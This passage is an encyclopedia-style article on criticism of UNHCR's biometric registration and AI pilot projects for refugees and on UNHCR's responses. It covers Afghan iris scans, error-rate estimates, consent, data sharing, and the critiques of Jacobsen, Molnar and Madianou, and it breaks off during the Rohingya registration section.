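# Criticism of UNHCR for testing technology and AI on refugees, and UNHCR's replies

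## UNHCR's technology projects and its Innovation Service

Since 2002, the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) has used iris scans, fingerprint databases and, later, predictive models and other artificial intelligence on people who depend on it for aid. Scholars and human rights groups object that this turns refugees into test subjects, because people who need food or papers can hardly refuse. UNHCR defends the technology as a way to give people a secure identity, prevent fraud and use limited funds more efficiently. The debate often conflates UNHCR's biometric registration, the much smaller trials that its Innovation Service funds, and the border technology that states run for their own purposes.

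### Refugees, donors and host states

The UN General Assembly created UNHCR in 1950 to protect refugees and to help them return home, settle where they are or move to a third country. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026), there were 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025, and 35.6 million of them came under UNHCR's mandate. The other 6 million are Palestinians, whom a separate UN agency looks after. UNHCR also works with stateless people and with people who have fled within their own countries. In total, UNHCR set out to protect and assist 129.4 million people in 2025.

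People who flee often arrive without papers. Registration with UNHCR, or with a host government that UNHCR supports, establishes their identity and legal status, and is usually the first step towards rations, cash or resettlement. About 1.9 million refugees and asylum-seekers in 88 countries went through registration in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026). That year, 400 refugees lost their place on a food aid list because of a dispute over biometric checks, the trade news site Biometric Update reported in *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*.

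UNHCR itself depends on donors and governments. Marie-Eve Loiselle writes in *UNHCR and Biometrics* that voluntary contributions make up 85 percent of its budget and that it works in a country only as the guest of the government. Donors want proof that their money reaches the right people. Host governments want to know who is on their territory, and resettlement countries want to know whom they are admitting. UNHCR cannot easily refuse any of them, and it has less room to refuse now than a few years ago. Its income fell by $1.246 billion in 2025, to $3.932 billion, which covered 37 percent of the needs it had identified. By January 2026 it had cut 6,600 positions, more than a third of its workforce.

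### How biometric registration works

Biometrics identify people by measuring physical features. When UNHCR staff first meet a person, they capture up to ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of the face, Ryo Inoue explains on UNHCR's website. According to Biometric Update's article *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances*, the fingerprint software collects images for 30 seconds, with a quality threshold that starts high and drops to the lowest level UNHCR can accept. Presumably this lets people with worn fingertips enrol.

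Biometric software reduces each image to a template, a set of numbers that describes features such as the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or fork. It compares two templates, rather than the images themselves, by computing a similarity score, and it reports a match if the score passes a set threshold.

UNHCR keeps fingerprint and iris records in a central database, the Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS). Staff can check a new arrival against records from every site that uses the system to see whether the person has already registered under another name. A separate application, proGres, stores names, family ties and case histories. When a household comes to collect food, staff use a distribution list, which they can generate from proGres. According to UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems*, the collector gives a fingerprint or iris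 scan, and another tool checks it against BIMS and records who took what. A household can name someone else to collect on its behalf.

In Jordan and other parts of the Middle East, UNHCR uses a second system, from IrisGuard, which takes two iris scans and a photograph. Refugees there have bought food in camp supermarkets and withdrawn cash from Cairo Amman Bank ATMs by looking into a scanner, without a card or PIN.

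Every such system makes two kinds of error. A false match treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match fails to recognise someone who is in the database. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. In a test of one of its face recognition algorithms, Innovatrics allowed one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update reported that, at that setting, the algorithm failed to match 0.28 percent of genuine pairs of visa photographs and 1.66 percent of genuine pairs from identity cards.

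Even a one-in-a-million error rate can produce false matches in a large database. UNHCR held 15.8 million facial photographs in September 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR adopting biometric face image quality standard for refugee ID documents*. At that error rate, a search of one new face against all of them would return about sixteen wrong people. Combining fingerprints with irises, as BIMS does, greatly reduces that number. UNHCR is nevertheless considering using faces to find duplicate registrations, and staff would then have to sort the false matches from the true ones.

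### The spread of biometrics since 1999

In 1999, after the Kosovo crisis, UNHCR and Microsoft started Project Profile to register refugees who had no identity documents, according to *Humanitarian Innovation in Forced Displacement* (Lyamuya, 2024). In 2002 UNHCR began to scan the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan so that nobody could claim the return grant twice. It developed proGres in 2003 and rolled out BIMS in 2015. Both now belong to the Population Registration and Identity Management Eco-System (PRIMES), a set of tools that can also exchange data with host governments and with partners such as the UN's World Food Programme (WFP).

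UNHCR's use of biometrics has grown quickly since then. It used biometrics in 69 operations in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UN biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia*, and Lyamuya cites a figure of 79 from 2022. In mid-2026, UNHCR's head of biometrics, Sam Jefferies, told a workshop that more than 95 countries use BIMS, IrisGuard or both. According to Loiselle, the number of people in BIMS rose from 8.8 million in 2019 to 15.7 million at the end of 2023.

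UNHCR says it uses biometrics to reduce fraud, speed up processing, and give proof of identity to people who have none. Loiselle accepts these reasons and adds that UNHCR also faced outside pressure. In the Grand Bargain, an agreement between donors and aid agencies, UNHCR promised to extend biometric registration to 75 country operations by 2020. A 2008 UNHCR paper described iris scanning as "important in securing the support and confidence of donors". After the attacks of September 2001, states also wanted more reliable identification of the people they might resettle. The funding crisis now adds to the pressure. Jefferies said that with fewer staff to register people, the agency must do more online, and it plans remote facial checks.

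### The Innovation Service

UNHCR opened a small innovation unit in April 2012, ten years after the first iris scans. António Guterres, then High Commissioner, wanted it to capture and reward new ideas inside the agency, according to a case study by the University of Geneva's i2i Hub, *The United Nations Refugee Agency (UNHCR)*. The unit had four staff and at first raised its own money. The IKEA Foundation covered half of the initial two-year budget, as UNHCR (2014) told its Standing Committee, and HP and the delivery company UPS gave smaller sums. By the time UNHCR made its own first contribution, of $282,000, the unit had raised more than $800,000 privately.

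Chris Earney, the unit's deputy head, told the Geneva researchers that most of the early field projects failed. The unit built thematic "labs" but gave them up by the end of 2016. In 2017 it became the Innovation Service, with more emphasis on training staff than on products. Belgium and Luxembourg joined its funders, and by about 2019 it had thirteen staff. UNHCR now also uses the names UNHCR Innovation and Innovation Section.

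The Innovation Service's first grant programme, the Innovation Fund, supported 34 projects between 2016 and early 2020. *Evaluation of UNHCR's Innovation Fund* (Tanner and Mwenda, 2020) found that the Service had set no clear objectives for either funding round. Projects received $20,000 to $80,000 and had four to nine months to spend it. The second round concentrated on themes such as data, artificial intelligence and modelling, so more of the work took place at headquarters and in larger offices, and less was done in the field or by refugees themselves. The evaluators advised the Service to reinstate the requirement that applicants work with the people UNHCR serves.

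Four funds have replaced the original one. They cover digital projects, data, environment and climate, and refugee-led organizations. Only UNHCR staff can apply to the first three. According to UNHCR's *FAQs* (2026) on the data fund, the innovation team scores proposals and draws up a longlist, and technical experts from headquarters and the regional bureaus then score them again. A steering committee hears the shortlisted teams and chooses which projects to fund. Budgets run from $25,000 to $125,000, and projects can last up to 18 months. Teams report every quarter and at the end of the project.

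The scoring covers novelty, likely impact, community involvement in the design, and practical viability, including measures against foreseeable risks. Consent and data protection are not separate criteria but fall under UNHCR's general rules. In *Areas of Exploration*, a guide for applicants, UNHCR promises to adhere to its policies, human rights and humanitarian ethics. The guide also has a heading on "experimentation, failure, and responsible risk-taking in humanitarian contexts", so UNHCR uses the language of experiment, as its critics do.

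Successful pilots can move to an Accelerator that Luxembourg supports. UNHCR's *Building change with colleagues & communities* reports 246 projects in 82 countries and 383,000 people reached, while another UNHCR web page lists "180+" projects.

### Data and AI projects

Many of the Service's grants have nothing to do with data, and pay for things like water management or the repair of solar panels. The best known of its older data and AI projects, several of which Lyamuya describes, are these:

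- **Project Jetson (Somalia):** forecasts of how many displaced people will arrive in each region.
- **Hate speech monitoring:** machine learning that looks for xenophobia against refugees in social media posts.
- **Cox's Bazar epidemic model (Bangladesh):** a simulation of movement and contact in refugee camps, for planning against COVID-19.
- **Refworld classifier:** automatic sorting of citations in UNHCR's collection of refugee law.
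- **Community assessments (El Salvador):** generative AI for analysing what communities say about their needs.
- **Global early warning system:** forecasts of forced displacement, now in the Accelerator.

The round that began in 2025 runs through 2026. UNHCR's *Our 2025 projects* includes the following:

- **Iran:** a virtual assistant for basic questions, in an operation that can answer only 10 to 15 percent of about 500,000 calls a year.
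- **India:** a large language model that sorts refugees' emails by topic and urgency and refers them to staff.
- **Pakistan:** an AI-supported guide to education and work routes abroad for Afghans.
- **Pakistan and Afghanistan:** an app that reads personal details from identity documents into survey forms.
- **Tanzania:** forecasts of medicine needs in two camps with more than 260,000 residents.
- **Brazil:** a simulation, built on registration data, of how long people stay in shelters.
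- **Niger:** predictions of conflict, hunger and other risks in areas that aid workers cannot reach.
- **Chad:** AI analysis of drone and satellite images of displacement sites.
- **Several regions:** building maps and damage assessments from satellite images.
- **Global:** a test of survey questions that identify refugees and displaced people.
- **Global:** an app that records consent when UNHCR uses someone's photograph or words in publicity.

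None of these descriptions mentions fingerprints or iris scans. If the assistant in Iran misinforms a caller, or the model in India ranks an urgent email too low, the error affects one identifiable person. The forecasts in Tanzania could do harm even without personal files, because a bad forecast could leave a clinic without medicine.

### Who runs what

Biometric registration is part of UNHCR's registration and identity management work. Staff in country operations carry it out, often with the host government, on systems that UNHCR maintains centrally. According to UNHCR, its Global Data Service in Copenhagen works on the quality of registration photographs. The Innovation Service runs none of this. At the end of 2023, BIMS held records on about forty times as many people as the Service says it has reached in total. Complaints about iris scans or shared fingerprints concern UNHCR as a whole,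 and little in the Innovation Service's record can confirm or refute them.

The Innovation Service's work partly overlaps with UNHCR's other technology projects. UNHCR's *Innovation journey* reports that a messaging service the agency's innovators helped to scale now feeds into the Digital Gateway, the online portal of PRIMES. UNHCR plans to add face recognition to that portal.

### Consent, function creep and "do no harm"

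Informed consent means that a person agrees freely, understands the purpose and the risks, and can refuse without losing anything. UNHCR's 2018 guidance allows people to decline biometrics on legitimate grounds and identify themselves in another way. But UNHCR accepts in its 2015 data protection policy and related guidance that free consent is sometimes impossible, for instance when a person's only income is aid. It can then rely on other grounds, such as its mandate or the person's vital interests. Loiselle finds that talk of consent "sounds hollow" on those terms.

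Criticizing UNHCR for relying on its mandate instead of consent is a little harsh. European data protection law also lets public bodies process data without consent, and invoking a mandate may be more honest than collecting signatures from people who cannot refuse. But Europeans can take those bodies to court, while UNHCR has immunity from national courts. UN auditors found in 2016 that refugees received less information at biometric registration than UNHCR's policy required, and that staff knew little of the policy in all five country operations the auditors reviewed.

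Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Loiselle gives an example from Kenya, where UNHCR handed refugee registration to the government in 2016 and the biometric data went into the national register. An estimated 40,000 people in the refugee records turned out to be Kenyan citizens. Some had registered as children, and when they turned eighteen, the state refused them identity cards because their fingerprints marked them as foreigners. Under a 2019 agreement, UNHCR also sends the US Department of Homeland Security the biometrics of refugees it refers for resettlement. The department can keep the data for 75 years, even for people who never reach the United States.

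"Do no harm" is the humanitarian principle that aid must not expose people to further harm. UNHCR applies it to new technology in its guide for applicants, which lists bias, opacity, misuse and loss of trust as risks. The principle is hard to apply to registration, because a fair judgement has to weigh the danger of a database against the danger of leaving people unregistered and without papers.

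### The critics

Three scholars have shaped most of the criticism. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, wrote *The Politics of Humanitarian Technology* (2015), which covers the Afghan iris scans. Mirca Madianou, a professor of media and communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, introduced the term "technocolonialism" in 2019 and has written about the registration of Rohingya refugees. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, studies the technology that governments and agencies use on people crossing borders.

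## Jacobsen and Molnar on refugees as test subjects

Jacobsen and Molnar both describe refugees as test subjects, but they rely on different cases. Jacobsen's main evidence is the iris scan that UNHCR required of Afghans going home from Pakistan. Molnar draws mostly on cases from the borders of European states, although she has also criticized the UN's use of iris scans for payments in Jordan.

### The iris scans of returning Afghans

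After the Taliban lost power in 2001, UNHCR helped Afghan refugees return home. Each person received $5 to $30 for transport, and families also received household goods and wheat. Some people went back to Pakistan and claimed again. Staff looked for them by interviewing families and trying to remember faces, until UNHCR started testing iris recognition in Peshawar at the end of September 2002. The scan was compulsory for everyone over 16 who wanted to register there. In UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002), staff member Rifaat Tajik looked forward to fewer disputes: "How can they argue now, the machine can't make a mistake."

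In the pilot, UNHCR registered about 15,000 refugees and rejected some 200, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. It then opened more centres. In July 2003 it lowered the minimum age from twelve to six, because it suspected adults of taking the same children through repeatedly. The check had four steps:

1. A camera photographed the iris, and software turned the image into a numerical code.
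2. The computer compared that code with every code already stored from all the iris centres.
3. If none matched, the system kept the new code and the person could collect the grant in Afghanistan.
4. If one matched, UNHCR treated the person as a repeat claimant and refused the grant.

UNHCR stored the codes without names, ages or destinations to protect people's privacy. Jacobsen and Karl Steinacker describe the drawback in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age*, a 2021 blog post for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Steinacker had been in charge of registration and biometrics at UNHCR for several years, so the post is partly an insider's account. Because nothing connected a stored iris with a person, a returnee whom the computer had matched by mistake could not show that the iris was someone else's, and staff could not override the match. According to the post, this flaw came to light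 only fifteen years after the system was introduced. By 2021 the database held well over four million images. UNHCR never used the design elsewhere, and its current system links each image to a person so that staff can check a doubtful match.

Jacobsen, in *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology*, calls the programme an experiment and quotes UNHCR's phrase "experimental iris testing". This applies the phrase too broadly, since UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) uses it only for one centre in the Afghan city of Khost, where UNHCR wanted to see if the system could run inside Afghanistan. But the same article calls the start in Peshawar a "test project", and UNHCR's representative in Pakistan, Hasim Utkan, admitted to "initial hesitation about how well it would work".

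UNHCR also called the programme the first field use of such technology in the world, but refugees were not the first people to have their irises scanned. Daugman (2005), who invented the algorithms UNHCR used, explains in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* that Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport and the border posts of the United Arab Emirates had used them since 2001. The new conditions in Peshawar were the heat, the dust and the dependence of the people being scanned. Daugman accepted as "valid" the criticism that nobody had published large-scale test statistics. He published some in 2005, well over two years after UNHCR had made the scan compulsory, which supports Jacobsen on this point.

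### How many wrongful refusals were likely

The number of possible errors grows much faster than the database, because each new person's iris is compared with every code already stored. After N people, the computer has made N(N−1)/2 comparisons, or about 8 trillion for four million irises. Multiplying this by the false match rate per comparison gives the expected number of wrongful matches.

Daugman's rates come from 632,500 irises in the Emirates' border database. The threshold here is the largest share of digits in which two matching codes may differ, so a lower one is stricter. Applied to four million irises, three of the published rates give these results:

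| Threshold (share of digits that differ) | False match rate per comparison | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 27.2% | 1 in 13 billion, observed | about 615 |
| 26.2% | 1 in 200 billion, observed | about 40 |
| 25.0% | 1 in 2 trillion, theoretical | about 4 |

UNHCR's press accounts do not give the programme's match threshold. Daugman adds, in the University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, that the software tightens the threshold as a database grows, so the risk of a false match in a whole search stays near one in a million. Four million searches would produce about four false matches. Daugman has an interest in defending his own algorithms. But his data also suggest that poor images mainly make two pictures of the same eye look less alike, so dust on a lens in Peshawar would have let repeat claimants through more often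 than it caused honest ones to be refused.

Critics have published much higher estimates. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016), Jacobsen assumed an error rate of 3 percent and calculated 60,000 false matches in a population of two million. That would require about one false match in 33 million comparisons, a rate that Daugman's figures reach only at a threshold far looser than he recommends for a national database. *The biometric assemblage* (Madianou, 2019) suggests that up to 11,800 people may have lost aid through error. It applies a similar rate to the 396,000 people whom UNHCR had turned away by 3 October 2002. The iris test was then in its first week, and UNHCR had reported fifteen rejections from it. Staff had rejected almost all the others through interviews and similar checks, so an iris error rate does not apply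 to them.

All these figures are estimates of possible wrongful refusals, and Jacobsen and Steinacker describe no documented cases. But the anonymous storage that prevented people from contesting a match also prevents anyone from counting the mistakes now, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. Even a few would have mattered, because each family affected stood to lose several months of food as well as the cash.

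Interviewers made mistakes too. Tajik recalled that refugees complained of unfair treatment and that "you could really doubt your own judgement". Comparing the two methods would require knowing how many honest people the interviewers turned away, which UNHCR did not measure either. The iris scan may well have been more accurate, but it was worse in that refugees could not argue with it as they could with an interviewer.

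### Harm when the technology works

Jacobsen distinguishes the harm technology does when it fails from the harm it does when it works. In one example of failure, a fault in the registration system in Mauritania led to 6,500 refugees being denied aid in 2013, according to Chicago Policy Review. Jacobsen, Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Sean Martin McDonald describe further cases from Kenya in *Do no harm* (2017). Network failures delayed or cancelled food distributions in the camps, and technical faults left some refugees "inactive" or "pending" in the system, which delayed their aid.

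The second kind of harm comes from correct matches. Once a refugee's iris or fingerprint is in a database, other people can search for it. The registration system in Kenya's Dadaab camps was designed to compare refugees' fingerprints with those of Kenyan voters. Better accuracy would not have helped the Kenyan citizens who could not get identity cards because their prints were in the refugee records, since the search worked as intended.

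It therefore matters to refugees who can see their data. In 2013 UNHCR invited bids for a new biometric system, and bidders asked if it planned to exchange data with governments and other partners. UNHCR replied: "Whether or not UNHCR exchanges data with partners, is not relevant." In an article from the University of Copenhagen (2023), Jacobsen was still warning that the danger grows with the amount of data UNHCR keeps.

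The Afghan database's anonymous codes would have been of little use to the Taliban in 2021. The US military, however, had collected biometrics that identified Afghans who worked with coalition forces, and Jacobsen and Steinacker feared that the Taliban would use captured devices to find them. A design that protects people from a hostile government can leave them without a remedy against a false match, and a design that provides a remedy can expose them to such a government. Jacobsen and Steinacker concluded that agencies should first ask if they need the data at all, and delete it when they no longer do. They wrote that if the returnees fled to Pakistan again, the iris database would serve no purpose and UNHCR should prepare to destroy it.

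In *Making design safe for citizens* (2010), Jacobsen argues more boldly that trials on refugees helped to perfect technology for people elsewhere. Iris recognition fits this poorly, since airports used it first. UNHCR's success stories may still have helped to sell the technology, as *Do no harm* suggests, but that is a claim about marketing and needs separate evidence.

### What makes aid experimental

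*Do no harm* generalizes from the Afghan case. It defines experimentation as a structured process for testing whether a new product or approach works. The problem starts when an agency brings an untested method into an unstable setting, where the people it serves face the risks of both the method and the setting. A familiar method does not count as experimental just because aid workers use it in a dangerous place.

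The authors object mainly to trials without the safeguards of a proper experiment. Most industries whose products can hurt people must assess the harm before they sell at scale, but an aid agency can call its trial "innovation" and go ahead without doing so. In the blog post *Humanitarian Experimentation*, Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald (2018) wrote that such innovation often amounts to "human experimentation without accountability".

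Jacobsen and Molnar give several reasons why emergencies lower standards. When lives are at stake, doing nothing looks worse than trying something unproven, so checks beforehand and evaluation afterwards are less strict. People who depend on help can hardly withhold consent. Technology companies like to "fail fast", which is reasonable when they bear the losses, but in a camp, refugees bear them. A company can gain data and publicity even from a failed trial, and a partnership with the UN lets it work under the UN's legal immunity.

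The authors also see a colonial precedent in Bengal, where British officials used fingerprints to make sure that pensioners collected their money only once. UNHCR wanted the iris scan for a very similar purpose. The article's other examples come from outside UNHCR. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, aid organizations sought mobile phone records to trace infections, although the records show only a phone's approximate location, not who touched whom.

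The article then sorts the possible harms into three groups, which apply to aid organizations as well as to the people they serve:

- **Distribution of harm:** a new technology can shift risk onto the people least able to bear it. In Peshawar, the returnee paid for a false match.
- **Resource scarcity:** an agency that spends money and attention on an ineffective tool has less for other aid.
- **Legal liability and reputational damage:** an agency can break the law or lose the trust that allows it to work.

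This is useful as a checklist, but it gives no way to weigh a small risk of wrongful refusal against the food that fraud takes from other refugees. Jacobsen and Molnar put the burden of proof on the agency, but admit that it is hard to prove an untested method harmless. Taken strictly, their rule could block any first use, even a careful one. A more workable rule would require the agency to start small, keep the old method available, and publish the errors. UNHCR did start small with BIMS, trying it out on about 17,000 refugees in Malawi's Dzaleka camp in 2013 before the wider roll-out.

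### Molnar's testing grounds

*Technological Testing Grounds* (Molnar, 2020) is mainly about what states do to people who cross borders. Molnar and her colleagues interviewed more than 40 refugees, asylum-seekers and other migrants in Belgium and Greece, and held 35 meetings and interviews with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. The paper's examples include AI lie detectors at borders, automated decisions on immigration applications, and forecasts of movement across the Mediterranean.

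Molnar thinks these places become testing grounds because there is little regulation and the people affected have few ways to complain. Governments want control over migration and companies want customers, so together they decide which problems technology should solve. Molnar asks why they develop tools to catch liars at the border rather than racist border guards or wrongly refused asylum claims. This is a good question whether or not any particular lie detector works. Her interviews show how people experience border technology, but not how often it makes mistakes.

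Little of this evidence concerns UNHCR. One recommendation mentions UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration, and calls for compulsory human rights impact assessments and independent monitoring, especially of contracts with companies. Molnar's book *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024) extends the argument to other borders, including the one between the United States and Mexico. A government's use of a lie detector on travellers is not evidence against UNHCR's registration of refugees, even if both involve people with little power to refuse.

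### Iris payments in Jordan

Molnar has been more direct about UN aid in Jordan. UNHCR began registering refugees there with IrisGuard's scanners in 2013, according to Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty's *Re-assembling the surveillable refugee body in the era of data-craving* (2020). In 2017 WFP added Building Blocks, a payment system that uses a blockchain (a ledger shared between several computers). The system checks each iris scan at the supermarket till against UNHCR's database, and WFP then pays the shop.

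"The refugees are guinea pigs," Molnar says in Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?*. She says people would be outraged if their local grocery store introduced iris scans. The comparison works because those shoppers could go elsewhere. Sameera Sabbouh, a refugee in Azraq camp, told Context that the scans were tiring because they took two or three attempts, and that a fingerprint would have been preferable. Mohammad Jabbar al-Helak, another refugee there, trusted UNHCR and thought the scan much better than his old card, which was easy to lose.

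The digital rights group Access Now raised similar objections in *Iris scanning of refugees is disproportionate and dangerous* (2021). The group's policy manager, Marwa Fatafta, said, "When you have no choice, you can't consent." Access Now asked IrisGuard whether it had assessed the risks to human rights, who could use the data, and whether refugees could read a privacy policy in their own languages. IrisGuard had not replied after two weeks. UNHCR and WFP met Access Now in Jordan soon afterwards.

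IrisGuard director Simon Reed later told Context that the company keeps no data on refugees and follows European data protection law. UNHCR spokesman Roland Schoenbauer said that staff explain the purpose when they ask for permission, and that refugees who opt out receive the same assistance. He added that UNHCR "doesn't share biometric data with anybody under the sun". This may be true of the payment system in Jordan, but it is wrong about UNHCR as a whole, which has agreed to send biometrics to the US Department of Homeland Security.

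The opt-out matters more to the argument about consent. If refugees know about it and can use it without delay or suspicion, Fatafta's objection is much weaker. Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty describe the opposite situation as a "quasi-coerced alliance", in which a person who refuses one transaction can lose much more than it is worth. UNHCR could settle much of this by publishing how many refugees have opted out and how long they then waited for their money.

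IrisGuard's founder, Imad Malhas, has defended the data collection by arguing that refugees "become citizens of a country called UNHCR", which should therefore have the right to own their data. Twigt (2023), in *Doing Refugee Right(s) with Technologies?*, replies that UNHCR is not a state. Refugees also cannot vote it out or take it to a national court, so the analogy rather supports the critics' case. But Twigt accepts that, beyond some known cases, the harms of digital aid remain largely speculative.

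### Who measured the benefits

The evidence that biometrics reduce fraud and save money comes largely from UNHCR and WFP themselves.

In its 2003 *Afghanistan* briefing on the iris scans, UNHCR announced "big savings" and said that preventing identity fraud had saved UN agencies millions of dollars. Most of that money cannot have come from the scans. Ordinary checks had saved more than $8 million in travel grants before the scans began. By October 2003, the scans had caught about 1,000 repeat claimants among 202,000 people, saving at most $30,000 in cash grants, plus food and household goods. At the $2 per person that UNHCR gave for the pilot, they would have cost about $400,000. The scans may also have deterred many people from claiming twice, which could have been their main benefit, but UNHCR gave no estimate of this.

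The claim for Kenya is stronger. From October 2013, WFP and UNHCR checked the fingerprints of people who collected food in the Dadaab and Kakuma camps. Both agencies put the savings at $1.5 million a month. According to the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, they spent $5.1 million on developing and introducing the system, so it would have paid for itself in under four months. If the fingerprints did not match, staff could check a photograph or hold a short interview, a fallback that the Afghan scan lacked.

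WFP and UNHCR's own inspectors examined the system in March 2015 for the *UNHCR-WFP Joint Inspection Report of the Biometrics Identification System for food distribution* (2015). When Lepapa (2026), in *Project Profile*, asked how much food the camps had previously lost, and where in the supply chain, neither agency answered. A 2016 audit of BIMS found that it was difficult to assess accurately how much biometrics had reduced fraud. Madianou notes that only one of the five country operations the auditors reviewed used biometrics to identify people at distributions.

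A fall in the number of rations also does not show who lost them. The agencies attributed the fall largely to local people who had registered as refugees and to refugees who had left and sold their cards. Gianluca Iazzolino, who studied the system in Kakuma, told Lepapa that poor Somali refugees had sold rations because they were not allowed to work, and that biometrics ended this. Those families lost income, though donors may reasonably call the change a saving.

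Critics often reply that the worst fraud happens inside the agencies. Lepapa cites an audit in which UNHCR staff had committed 54 of 61 reported fraud cases in 2018 and 2019, and partners the other seven. The audit presumably did not count fraud by refugees, since it attributed no cases to them, so the figures cannot show whether fraud by insiders or by refugees is larger.

WFP says that Building Blocks has saved about $2.5 million in bank fees in Jordan. The system reaches more than a million people in Jordan and Bangladesh, so the saving is less than $2.50 per person over several years. The saving comes from the payment method and is not evidence for iris scans, since a card could in principle use the same ledger. The more obvious benefit for refugees is convenience, if the scanner works the first time.

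### Experiment or routine

UNHCR has used biometrics for more than twenty years. *Do no harm* already called them "established" in 2017 but still included them among its examples of experimentation, arguing that experimental features still shape how they work. This stretches the paper's own definition, which is based on the use of untested methods. "Experiment" accurately describes the first scans in Peshawar and Khost and the early days of Building Blocks, but it is a poor description of a fingerprint check that staff have carried out for years with a known fallback.

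A system can be used for years without being tested, though. Millions of Afghans passed through the iris system before anyone noticed that anyone wrongly matched had no remedy. The stronger criticism of routine registration is that UNHCR has expanded it without publishing how often it wrongly refuses people or how much fraud it prevents. The remote facial checks UNHCR now plans will be new in the sense Jacobsen and her co-authors meant, and UNHCR can still measure the checks' errors before anyone's aid depends on them.

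## Madianou's technocolonialism and the Rohingya registration

Jacobsen and Molnar mostly ask who bears the risk of new technology and whether those people agreed to it. Madianou asks why aid agencies want the technology and who gains from it, and argues that it renews colonial relations of dependency. Madianou's main case involving UNHCR is the registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, whose data reached the government they had fled.

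### What "technocolonialism" means

Madianou uses the term "technocolonialism" to describe how digital technology, aid structures and market forces together revive colonial dependency. Following the sociologist Aníbal Quijano and the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler, Madianou argues that inequalities created by empires outlast them, often unnoticed, so the theory does not require anyone to rule refugees as a colony. In a refugee camp, aid workers question refugees and measure their bodies, and the refugees comply. Political decisions, such as which ethnic groups a form lists, then look like neutral facts in the resulting database.

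Madianou prefers "colonialism" to "imperialism" because colonialism centred on extracting resources, from minerals to labour, and data is now a resource too. Other scholars write of "data colonialism", but Madianou finds that some of them neglect the inequality between the global North and South. According to the website Bot Populi's review of Madianou's later book, these scholars see a break between historical colonialism and today's data economy, whereas Madianou sees continuity.

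Refugees' data help agencies prove their impact to donors and win further grants. Trials in camps let companies test products, gain publicity and enter new markets. Madianou calls this extraction, because refugees supply the data and carry the risk while others take the value. The word fits the companies' gains better than the agencies' grants, since refugees also benefit when an agency keeps its funding. Jacobsen raised a different objection in a seminar quoted by Bot Populi: a gold mine leaves a village poorer, but biometric data can also make people less safe.

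Madianou's 2019 study of technocolonialism draws on 37 interviews with donors, aid organizations, government representatives, businesspeople, software developers, volunteers and affected people. Madianou also observed hackathons and innovation labs and followed online debates about humanitarian data. The fieldwork ran from July 2016 to May 2019, with most interviews held in London, New York, Athens and Washington and some by video call. These methods are a good way to learn why agencies and companies adopt technology, but a weaker basis for describing what happened to the Rohingya, for which Madianou relies largely on press reports.

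### The five logics

Madianou identifies five motives, or "logics", behind digital aid. They often operate together, and only two of the examples below are UNHCR's own work.

| Logic | Motive | Example | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Give affected people a say | A feedback app for Rohingya refugees | An intergovernmental agency that Madianou does not name |
| Audit | Show donors that aid is well spent | Iris scans of returning Afghans, from 2002 | UNHCR |
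| Capitalism | Gain publicity, data and markets | A $45 million partnership with the data firm Palantir, 2019 | WFP |
| Solutionism | Find a technical fix for a social problem | A 36-hour hackathon, 2018 | The Vatican, with Google and Microsoft as co-sponsors |
| Securitization | Treat refugees as a security threat | Sharing refugees' data with governments | UNHCR |

The feedback app was supposed to let refugees comment on their aid. Its website listed other uses: tracking outputs, monitoring projects and sharing results with colleagues, governments and donors. Madianou concludes that the app served auditing more than accountability. That may be right, but a website that markets a tool to agencies will describe its benefits to them. Data on how often staff acted on complaints would be better evidence. The hackathon is a clearer case, since only one of its ten judging criteria concerned the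 problem the entrants were meant to solve.

The securitization example comes from the UN's 2016 audit of biometrics. Madianou reports that UNHCR operations had shared refugees' personal data with the governments of the Central African Republic, India and Thailand without assessing how well those governments protected data. Of the five examples, this is the closest to what happened in Bangladesh.

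### What the book adds

*Technocolonialism: When Technology for Good is Harmful* (2025) says more about AI, covert experiments and resistance. Madianou had already argued in 2019 that biometrics cannot exist without AI. That overstates AI's role in UNHCR's first iris scans, because the software compared codes digit by digit. The book raises the concern that when agencies use chatbots to collect feedback, people have to fit complicated grievances into categories the software can handle.

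Madianou calls covert trials "surreptitious experimentation". An agency can build a new technology into the system that distributes food, so refugees may not know a trial is under way and could not opt out if they did. This strengthens Jacobsen's point about consent, because nobody can agree to a trial they have not heard of. But the term may be too broad, since it could cover every software update. The charge is most convincing where the agency or its partner was using the system to learn whether something worked.

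The book also describes "mundane resistance", meaning workarounds, non-use and quiet refusal. In *Contesting Technocolonialism*, Madianou (2022) describes how aid agencies combined local radio with a messaging platform to spread information after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, and how listeners used it for song dedications. Madianou admits that such acts change little. In *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, York (2026) praises the book but finds its account of resistance underdeveloped and its main focus still on domination.

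### The registration in Bangladesh

More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after Myanmar's army attacked them in August 2017. The Bangladeshi home ministry registered them first. It passed the data to UNHCR under a January 2018 agreement, and the two then registered refugees jointly from June 2018 to December 2019, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief*. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and recorded families, places of origin and relatives abroad. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services.

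Madianou treats the government's registration of the Rohingya and its joint registration with UNHCR as a single exercise, and says that a private contractor carried it out. A source Madianou cites for the contractor dates from 2017, before the joint registration began.

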